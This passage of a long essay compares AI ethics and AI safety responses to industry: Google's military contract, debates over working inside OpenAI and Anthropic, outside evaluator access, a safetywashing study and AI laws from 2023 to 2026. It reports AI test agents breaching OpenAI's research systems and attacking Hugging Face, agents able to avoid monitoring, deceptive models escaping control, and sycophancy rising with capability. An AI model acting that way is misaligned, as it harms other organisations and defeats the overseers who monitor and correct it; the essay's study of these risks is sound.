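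Turner collected about 250 signatures on a petition to Jeff Dean, who had also signed the 2018 pledge, and persuaded Dean to support Anthropic in court. He wrote a 25-page proposal for contract limits and a review body, which Hassabis passed to two senior policy staff, but they never gave Turner an assessment. More than 600 employees signed a separate letter against classified work, but the deal became public on 27 April, and the letter's organizers responded that "Maven is not over", according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Turner left on 9 June without another job.

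Others have followed, and Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that multiple employees publicly cited the deal as their reason for resigning. Dean left in August, but Turner says there is no public evidence that the contract was the reason. The 2018 protest made Google give up a contract, but this one won no binding limits.

Turner's reasons for leaving could have come from an ethics scholar, but he is also extremely worried about extinction. *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that at a conference in October he put the chance that AI will kill humanity within ten years at one in three and called for a slowdown of the largest training runs. At that probability, anyone who compares expected deaths must rank extinction above autonomous weapons. Turner evidently thought he should act on autonomous weapons anyway.

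Turner also thinks the contract adds to the risk of extinction. One of the best ways to catch a deceptive model is to read its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering, but the reader needs the right training. Turner expects Google's models to run in sealed military data centres that send nothing back to Google and where, by default, nobody has that training. A model trying to escape control would be weakly supervised there and have access to powerful officials and infrastructure. He hopes the military will develop these skills. His account of the data centres is partly a guess, since the arrangements are secret, but classified systems do have to be isolated from commercial networks.

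His ethical and safety concerns would lead him to reject different contracts. His proposal would have banned targeting without human control and the profiling of whole populations, but allowed missile defence. A missile-defence system on an unmonitored server would therefore be ethically acceptable to him but still dangerous by his safety argument. He would reject a system for profiling whole populations on ethical grounds, even if trained staff had read its every step and so resolved his safety concern.

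## Working inside AI companies or opposing them from outside

Gebru, Mitchell and Turner all tried to change Google as employees, and none of them works there now. OpenAI and Anthropic are a better test of whether people who think AI is dangerous should work for the companies that build it. The founders of both companies worried about what AI might do and promised to develop it more carefully than others would.

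### The case for working inside

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the fullest version of the argument for working inside AI companies. It starts from the prediction that very capable AI is coming soon. The computing power used for the largest models had been growing tenfold a year. Anthropic expected it to grow about another thousandfold in five years, and put the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade at more than 10 percent.

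The essay barely explains why AI progress would happen anyway if cautious people refused to take part. Computing power grows because companies buy it. Several of Anthropic's founders had measured the scaling laws and led the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI, so they were forecasting progress they had helped to cause.

Anthropic's next premise is that nobody knows how to make such systems reliably behave well. People may be unable to judge a system that outthinks them, just as a novice can't spot a grandmaster's bad moves. The company argues that researchers need the largest models to learn how to make these systems behave well. Some dangers, such as skilled deception, may appear only near human level, and some safety methods don't work on small models. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models can prove it. Ordinary customer access isn't enough, because researchers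 have to look inside the model and retrain it.

Anthropic mostly implied the last premise, that a careful company among the leaders can raise everyone's standards. It said it planned to commit publicly to building more powerful models only if it could meet safety standards, and to letting an outside organization evaluate the models. It also hoped that if safety research made models more useful, other developers would invest in it. If alignment proved practically impossible, the company would "sound the alarm" so that the world could stop.

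In his notes page *Anthropic*, Matuschak objects that the essay never discusses anyone's incentives. Founders, funders and employees all stand to gain from going faster, so a claim that they will hold back needs a long defence. He adds that the essay doesn't explain how Anthropic's conduct would affect other laboratories.

That omission matters a great deal in the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, where a careful company does most of its good or harm through its effect on rivals. Suppose a third team that always takes full precautions joins the earlier example of two teams, which each chose a safety level of 0.5. If the rivals don't change their safety levels, the careful team wins about 4 percent of races, and the chance of disaster falls only from 50 to 48 percent. If both rivals follow its example and raise their safety to 0.6, the chance falls to 37 percent. But if they treat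 it as one more competitor and cut their safety to one third, the level the model predicts for three ordinary teams, the chance rises to 66 percent.

### The case for staying outside

Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded AI Now, worked at Google for more than a decade and helped organize a mass walkout there in 2018. In *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021), she argues that the celebrated advances in AI came mainly from data and computing power that a few corporations own, rather than from scientific breakthroughs. Anyone studying modern AI needs those resources, so the companies can influence which questions researchers ask and what the public learns. She compares this with the American military's influence over science during the Cold War, when dissenting researchers risked punishment. The usual name for this problem is corporate capture, in which companies gain control of research on themselves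 through funding, jobs, data or computing power.

Whittaker and Anthropic agree that research on modern AI depends on resources that only a few companies have. Anthropic concludes that people who care about safety should run one of those companies, but Whittaker expects such a company's interests to shape any research that depends on its resources.

She is as critical of AI ethics as of anyone else. In a passage that the sociologist Antonio Casilli posted to a mailing list, she writes that companies neutralize criticism partly by funding "their weakest critics", often AI ethics institutions that take the industry's present form for granted. Companies also offer "bias bounties", rewards for finding bias in software, which make discrimination look like a bug for engineers to fix. By this reasoning, an employee can freely report that a hiring tool is biased but will find it much harder to argue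 that the company shouldn't sell hiring tools.

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) tried to measure academics' dependence on technology companies. The title alludes to Project Whitecoat, the tobacco industry's covert effort to recruit scientists. Abdalla and Abdalla searched the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto for ties to 14 technology companies, including OpenAI. Their table of results leaves out professors whose ties they could not determine.

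| Professors | Direct funding from the companies | Any financial tie, including student grants and past jobs |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| At least one AI ethics paper since 2015 | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The 97 percent figure counts an internship from years ago the same as a current grant. Another 16 professors with ethics papers had published too little about their funding to classify, so the share with direct funding is between 39 and 71 percent. That share is also no higher among professors who write about ethics than among AI professors in general, which suggests that the companies were funding AI research broadly rather than singling out potential critics. Abdalla and Abdalla found similar ties outside computer science departments. Ten of 17 position papers on AI's social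 effects in *Nature* and *Science* had an author with a past or present financial tie.

These figures show how many researchers might feel pressure, but not whether it affects their conclusions. In 1998, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero compared 106 review articles on passive smoking and found that 94 percent of those by authors with tobacco industry ties concluded it was harmless, against 13 percent of the rest. Nobody has published a similar comparison for AI ethics. Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove that companies intend to influence academics, because no lawsuit has exposed internal documents as the tobacco cases did.

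Jobs at AI companies may make researchers more dependent on those companies than grants do. In *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, Schneier cites a 2025 estimate that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the following year than researchers with ten years' experience and average citations. A young scholar who hopes for such a job has a reason to be polite to AI companies even before receiving money from them.

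People can criticize a company they depend on. Crawford, for example, wrote *Atlas of AI* while she held a research post at Microsoft. But dependence plausibly makes some criticism risky for the critic, especially criticism of whatever earns the company the most money.

### Two companies founded on caution

OpenAI's founders announced it in December 2015 as a non-profit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". By 2019 they had decided that donations wouldn't pay for enough computing power. They created a for-profit subsidiary under the non-profit's control and capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Anything beyond that would go to the non-profit.

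Someone who favored working inside OpenAI would have expected investors' money to fund research on the largest models while the non-profit's board protected the mission, whereas an opponent would have expected the investors to weaken the limits on the company. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. Many of the employees had been about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. They may sincerely have thought the board was wrong, but their threat put pressure on the board meant to restrain the company.

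OpenAI proposed in December 2024 that the non-profit give up control, then dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also consider a stated public purpose. The new structure had no cap on returns. The non-profit kept about 26 percent of the shares and the power to appoint the board, while Microsoft held about 27 percent. The opponent's forecast was much more accurate here, and public officials did much to preserve the most important limit that survived.

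Anthropic began as a protest by insiders. Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) recounts that its founders quit OpenAI to form it in 2021. They made it a public benefit corporation from the start and later created a trust to choose a majority of its board. The trust's members own no shares in the company. An outside opponent would have predicted that the same need for money would turn Anthropic into another OpenAI.

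At first Anthropic behaved as its founders had promised, training the first version of its model, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and keeping it for safety research. OpenAI then released ChatGPT and won a huge lead with the public, so holding Claude back probably put Anthropic at a large disadvantage. But in March 2024 Anthropic advertised Claude 3 Opus as better than its rivals on most of the common tests. By September 2026, the Associated Press was describing Anthropic and OpenAI as fierce competitors, both preparing to sell shares to the public. Although Anthropic once held back a model, it hasn't shown that a company will keep doing so once it can take the lead.

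### Promises of computing power and restraint

In July 2023 OpenAI created a "superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever, one of its founders, and Jan Leike. The team had four years to learn how to control AI much more intelligent than people, and the company promised it 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far. This arrangement was ideal for those who favored working inside AI companies, because it let safety researchers work on the most advanced AI using the company's own machines.

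Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that it had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* reported that the team had never received anything close to the 20 percent of computing power it was promised. The promise covered only what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would have taken up a smaller share of the company's supply as that supply grew. If the supply tripled in a year, the promised amount would be less than 7 percent of the new total. OpenAI moved some of the researchers to other teams and continued to work on safety, but an opponent who had predicted that products would take priority whenever the two competed for computing power would have been right.

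That month, journalists also revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees in general, not only Kokotajlo, to promise not to criticize it or risk losing shares they had already earned. The company then dropped the practice. This is a much more direct form of capture than a professor's old research grant.

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined levels of danger, set safety measures for each, and committed the company to stop training more capable models if it couldn't put the measures in place in time. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Soon afterwards, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish their own. Anthropic appears to have raised its rivals' standards, at least on paper, which gives some support to the case for working inside AI companies.

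In February 2026 Anthropic removed the promise to stop regardless of what its rivals did. The revised policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds regular public risk reports with some outside review. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who had led the scaling-law study, told *TIME* that stopping while competitors kept going would help nobody.

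Kaplan may be right about the consequences, and an honest revision is better than a promise the company would have broken. But his reason is also the first premise of the argument for working inside AI companies. If powerful AI is coming anyway, a careful company always has a reason to continue, even when its own rules require it to stop. An opponent could have predicted the change from *Core views on AI safety* alone. The same reasoning makes it doubtful that Anthropic would stop in the pessimistic case the essay describes, unless its rivals or governments stopped too.

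### Resignations and dismissals

Jacob Coxon rejected that reasoning when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and left the industry altogether. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Coxon said the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure they were under, though he didn't call it fake. He also said that researchers who saw the danger continued because they expected a competitor to move faster, and that private companies shouldn't make such decisions alone.

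Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, two months before his first shares in the company would have vested, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. The timing is good evidence that he was sincere. His departure is weak evidence of misconduct by Anthropic, however, because he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast competitors. He was afraid that it would: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

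Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon but stayed at the company. He believed that Anthropic was "trying its best", but wrote that it had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. An opponent of the company would not have expected a senior employee to say this while it prepared to sell shares. But criticizing the company for what it has failed to do doesn't by itself delay a product. Coxon and Hubinger seem to agree about the danger, so they must disagree about what one more careful person inside the company can achieve.

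OpenAI dismissed three safety employees a few weeks later. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and that Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator. The third, Jasmine Wang, managed safety programmes.

OpenAI said an investigation found that the three safety researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specific reasons.

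The employees gave more detail. Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang's case concerned her access to an executive's email. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to the company's safety oversight bodies, says she was given access for recruiting and later asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. Balesni had been negotiating with other companies over keeping models' reasoning readable. The letter says that senior people knew of this work and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

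The two accounts are partly compatible. The letter concedes that OpenAI was writing its rules for the investigation as it went along, so Korbak may have broken a rule that nobody had clearly stated. Google's and Mitchell's accounts of her dismissal conflicted in a similar way. Outsiders can't judge the motive while OpenAI withholds its evidence. Whatever the motive, colleagues who can't tell which conversations with an evaluator would get them fired have reason to avoid all of them.

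An opponent would have expected a company to remove staff who got too close to outside investigators. The dismissals are consistent with that expectation but don't confirm it. Someone on the inside could reply that the three had achieved a great deal before they left. The letter credits Wang with coining the term "pacing", which 394 OpenAI employees used in a petition. The three asked OpenAI to keep models' reasoning monitorable, to write clear rules for working with outsiders, and to honour Altman's September promise to give evaluators the kind of access employees have. They didn't tell their former colleagues to resign.

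### Letting evaluators in

OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says that the company has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. METR took part in some of them, but signed non-disclosure agreements and said that it lacked the access for a proper evaluation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies have given it access to their models and let it use them for free. Unlike most of the professors in Abdalla and Abdalla's study, METR is financially independent of the companies in this way, but it can't do its job if they deny it access.

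Access improved in 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR needed the companies' approval to release non-public information, but it says they removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it notes.

In October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. It gives its other evaluators less access. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations can publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. The dismissed researchers had feared that the company would use their case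 to end its work with METR, but it did not.

METR had already used such access to run a three-week test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, and it reported the results on 22 October. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, found several ways an agent could avoid monitoring. They also found that when the test began, OpenAI was not monitoring its runs of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. No outside critic could have found this gap without the company's cooperation, so the episode is some of the best evidence for working with the companies.

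An opponent can point out that OpenAI widened access only after its agents had attacked another company and official investigations had begun. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Either AI company could end these arrangements, and neither has yet had to choose between heeding an evaluator's warning and going ahead with a very profitable launch.

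### Whether safety tests measure safety

Evaluators and employees also need tests that measure safety rather than general capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether models score better on safety tests simply because they are more capable. If so, a company could train a bigger model and advertise its higher scores as progress on safety, which the paper calls safetywashing. Several of the researchers worked at the Center for AI Safety, so this criticism came from within the AI safety field.

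They first gave 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. To combine the tests, they used a statistical method that finds the single scale along which the models differ most, and this scale accounted for about 71 percent of the variation. Then they ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation. For n models without ties, this is

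ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 0.8, or 80 percent. A negative figure means that more capable models tend to be less safe. The researchers treated anything between −40 and 40 percent as low.

| Safety test | Correlation with capability |
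|---|---|
| QuALITY: understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS: recognizing moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA: avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench: giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval: treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions: avoiding stereotypes | −37.3% |
| Sycophancy: not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
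| WMDP: lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the tests mostly rose with the models' capability, including tests of how well a model satisfies human preferences and of methods for supervising stronger AI. Both areas matter a great deal to safety researchers at the large companies. Scores on the bias tests mostly did not rise with capability, so companies can't assume that more capable models will be fairer. This supports ethics scholars who want separate work on discrimination. The sycophancy result supports safety researchers' fear that some faults get worse as models improve.

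Ren and colleagues evaluated safety tests, not the research that uses them. A safety method can be valuable even if the usual way of measuring it is poor, and a high correlation may simply mean that a real problem shrinks as models improve. The models they tested were also far weaker than today's, so the exact percentages may no longer hold. The study still shows why a company's rising safety scores are poor evidence that its insiders are making a difference. The researchers also note that academics have an incentive to describe ordinary capability research as safety work to win grants. Even funders outside companies who sincerely want safer AI can therefore distort research.

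### Insiders and opponents in both fields

Ethics scholars have more often opposed the companies, and safety researchers have more often joined them, but there are many exceptions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who come from one of the oldest AI safety organizations, argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that no laboratory should build superintelligence with present methods, and they want an international ban. PauseAI, a protest group concerned about extinction, demonstrates outside the companies' offices. Iason Gabriel studies the ethics of AI at Google DeepMind, and Margaret Mitchell works at Hugging Face. Anthropic has a team that studies AI's effects on society.

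People who refuse to work for the same company may do so for different reasons. Yudkowsky's objection would apply equally to a publicly owned laboratory building superintelligence. Whittaker's argument allows for a public laboratory if its researchers controlled their own data and computers and it didn't depend on the same corporations. Both could still accept that some inside work is useful. The evaluators found the gap in OpenAI's monitoring because the company gave them access. Attorneys general, who don't depend on OpenAI, helped keep its non-profit in control.

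So far, opponents' forecasts have been better about money and binding limits, and insiders' forecasts have been better about what people with access can discover and say. Anthropic gave up a contract by refusing the Pentagon's terms, which is awkward for opponents, although its chief executive made that decision without being forced to by his safety staff. Opponents would have more reason to reconsider if a company cancelled a major launch because its own researchers or evaluators objected. If the company launched the model despite their objections and they stayed, it would be hard to say what their presence had achieved.

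## AI laws, 2023–26: what each analysis asks governments to do

Companies have withdrawn enough voluntary promises to disappoint people in both AI ethics and AI safety, and both fields have turned to legislators. In Europe in 2023, groups from the two fields wanted much the same law. Because a bill has to state whom it binds and what they must do, this agreement counts against the claim that their diagnoses lead to opposite demands.

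### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. The proposal sorted AI by use and placed strict duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring. Because a language model has no fixed use, its developer would have had almost no duties, while a company that adapted the model to screen job applications would have had to meet all the high-risk requirements.

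In April 2023, Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues asked European lawmakers to regulate the whole process of developing general-purpose AI, from collecting and labelling data to testing (*Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI” in the EU’s AI Act*, 2023). They argued that a model's biases, and any private data it has memorized, carry over into every product that other companies build on it. Those companies usually can't inspect the training data, so only the model's developer can fix the problem. They objected to a draft that let developers avoid responsibility by telling customers not to use a model for anything high-risk, and compared such disclaimers to privacy notices that inform nobody. They also warned against approving a few narrow tests that companies could treat as a checklist.

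Gebru, Whittaker, Birhane and the leaders of AI Now signed the brief. Signatories from the safety side included Häggström, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, and several staff of the Centre for the Governance of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also signed. They could all agree because the brief's main claim, that harm can enter during development and customers can't remove it, fits both diagnoses. The harm can come from a biased dataset or from a badly chosen training reward.

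Safety groups also made requests. The Future of Life Institute had urged the EU to cover general-purpose systems, and in the same month as the brief it published *Policymaking in the Pause*, which called for outside audits, liability, national AI agencies and controls on access to large amounts of computing power. The Future Society, some of whose staff had signed the brief, later proposed tiers of duties, with the strictest for the most capable models. The requests differed mainly in scope. The brief called for a definition broad enough to include ordinary statistical models that predict patients' health or allocate welfare benefits, whereas safety groups focused mainly on the most capable models.

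The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has one set of rules that fits the ethics analysis and another that fits the safety analysis. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. If training took more than 10^25 operations (single steps of arithmetic), the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

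The Act follows the brief less closely than this suggests. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than about 10^23 operations to train and can generate text, speech, images or video. That leaves out the statistical models the brief was meant to include, which the Act covers only when somebody uses them for a high-risk purpose. A disclaimer no longer frees a developer from its own duties, but it can still spare the developer from giving documentation to a customer who ignores the disclaimer. The EU's 2025 code of practice lists four risks that developers of the largest models must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not among the four, although developers should consider it when they look for other risks.

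### California's SB 1047

In August 2024, the California Legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047*, which applied only to the top tier of AI models. It covered a model if training it took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered a retrained version of a covered model if the retraining took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The California State Assembly's analysis of an earlier version estimated that the main threshold was about ten times the computing used for any existing model.

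Before training such a model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol. It could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain causes. These included weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and a model that, with little supervision, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. An outside auditor would check the developer every year. If a violation caused harm or an imminent danger, the state could seek damages and a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30 percent for later violations.

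The bill required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. These included a model acting on its own in a way no user had requested, or a critical failure of the developer's controls, if the event demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Two years later, on 5 July 2026, an alarm at OpenAI revealed that the company's test agents had breached its research systems. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on 8 July, two days before the agents began to attack Hugging Face. The models might not have met the bill's thresholds, and a state lawyer might have achieved little in two days, but a report would have informed somebody outside the company before the attack.

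Safety groups led the campaign for SB 1047. The bill's sponsors included the Center for AI Safety's political arm and Encode Justice, and Hinton and Bengio supported it. Another sponsor, Economic Security California Action, campaigns against concentrated economic power. It had reason to like the bill's plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups that would otherwise depend on the large companies. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women also asked the governor to sign the bill.

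Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, and Linklaters' *A delicate balance* quotes OpenAI's warning that it would "stifle innovation and push talent out of California". Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Mozilla and Hugging Face, whose staff had signed the European brief, worried about the effect on developers who share their models freely. The best-known ethics institutes, AI Now and DAIR, were not prominent on either side of the campaign. Other groups concerned with discrimination were working on another California bill, AB 2930, which would have required companies to check automated decision tools for bias. AB 2930 died at the end of August without a final vote.

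Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. Newsom (2024) objected in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that the bill considered a model's size but not whether it was used for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He noted that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks in the previous 30 days. One of them, AB 2013, requires generative AI developers to publish a summary of their training data, whatever the model's size. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors had asked for something similar in 2021.

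Newsom's message vetoing SB 1047 only partly matches what AI ethics scholars had told the EU. Like him, they wanted rules that reached beyond the largest models. But they also said that regulating use alone would let developers escape regulation, whereas Newsom emphasized where a system is deployed. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar argument from the safety side. He argued that once companies have built an unsafe system, nobody can enforce limits on what users do with it or on what the system does. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, rejected the idea that it concerned a distant future. He told KQED that people were already trying to do the kinds of harm it covered.

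### What survived in SB 53

A year to the day after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a weaker bill by the same senator. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but drops the $100 million training-cost threshold, and its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The law also protects whistleblowers and provides for CalCompute. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists the concessions made to meet objections, including the removal of independent audits and of the attorney general's power to adjust the definitions. SB 53 also leaves out the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down.

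SB 53's new duty to report incidents is narrower. Loss of control of a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, although a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls can also count. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI had to report its agents' July breach, even though California passed the law partly with such events in mind.

Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom vetoed the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have stopped employers from relying only on software to discipline or dismiss workers. In 2024 he had signed many bills about present harms and vetoed the one about catastrophe. These decisions do not show one kind of law simply displacing the other. California has since moved back towards audits. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* describes a law that creates a state registry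 of AI auditors by 2029. It also notes that neither of the two bills Newsom had signed revived the shutdown duty.

### The fight over state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on states enforcing most of their AI laws. Opposition to preemption, when federal law overrides state law, united the two camps more than any safety bill had. Amba Kak of AI Now testified against the moratorium in Congress. Encode, the Future of Life Institute, unions and civil rights groups also opposed it. So did Amodei, who preferred a national transparency standard, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

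The ten-year moratorium would have suspended Colorado's law against discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, and prevented California from enforcing a successor to SB 1047. Foley & Lardner, a law firm, had contrasted the Colorado law's focus on particular uses of AI with SB 1047's focus on the size of models. Opposing the moratorium didn't require anyone to say which law was better, so although the vote is good evidence that the two camps had a common opponent, it is weak evidence that they wanted the same laws. Neither camp can take much credit for all 99 votes, since Senator Marsha Blackburn, who moved the amendment to remove the moratorium, wanted to protect a Tennessee law against AI imitations of musicians' voices.

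Republicans tried again that November to stop states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December, President Trump signed an order directing his administration to challenge state AI laws. The order named only Colorado's, but Axios' *AI+ Government* expected the administration to first challenge California's and New York's safety laws for frontier models, the most advanced ones. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt at preemption since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

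The coalition came under more strain in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and, in exchange, required audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), which reports that unions and consumer advocates objected. One safety group complained that the draft did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the institute LawAI, thought it the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but judged in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that its broad preemption would make it do more harm than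 good as written.

Preemption deprives safety advocates of bargaining power as well as particular laws. Hashim argues in *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* that each new state law strengthens the advocates' position in federal talks. In September 2026, Massachusetts was considering requiring outside evaluation every four months. Anthropic and safety groups supported the requirement, while OpenAI and Google opposed it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

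### Anthropic's draft and the proposed ban

In July, Obernolte and Trahan's draft led to the FRONTIER Act, which would require risk assessments, independent audits and incident reports. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes a co-sponsor as saying the act focuses on only a handful of companies. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had passed committee but none had reached a full House vote (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Meanwhile, Anthropic was showing lawmakers its own draft, which Politico published on 16 October.

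Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the risk had to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. It also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The July attack had limited immediate effects, so the government would probably have struggled to stop OpenAI's tests under these terms unless it could show that much worse harm was imminent.

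Most of the public anger came from safety advocates. Independent evaluators would have to register, but they would need no licence and the companies they evaluated could pay them. Bullock predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the draft would require the court to consider how blocking a model might harm its developer and users, but not the harm from leaving the model in use. Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft would override state laws on frontier AI. It would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. Hashim does consider its provisions on company security, escaped models and AI that automates AI research better than the FRONTIER Act's.

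Anthropic's draft bill left civil rights and child safety laws alone, so it mainly threatened laws that safety groups had won. Hashim argued from political economy that the company was putting its business interests before safety. A more sympathetic explanation is that Anthropic had reason to want a judge between itself and the executive, because the Pentagon had spent much of the year punishing it. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said the draft turned ideas the company had long promoted into legislative text and didn't include everything it wanted. He promised to revise the wording on preemption.

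Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had proposed a far more drastic bill in September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would forbid anyone to develop superintelligence and would pause advanced AI until a new federal department had written rules and begun to review models. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders is best known for opposing the power of the rich, and TechSpot's *New Bernie Sanders bill would ban superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the announcement included a call to stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that humans cannot control. That phrase combines the two diagnoses, but the measures in the sponsors' summary follow the safety one, because they deal with dangerous capabilities and do not cover wages, training data or hiring software.

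*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill. It has little chance in a Republican Congress. It also has a serious drafting problem, because its definition of superintelligence covers any system that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Reason magazine objected in November that this would criminalize AI that already exists. The objection is fair, since a model that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis and can also write software and legal briefs might well qualify. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that improves itself, a priority for the next Congress.

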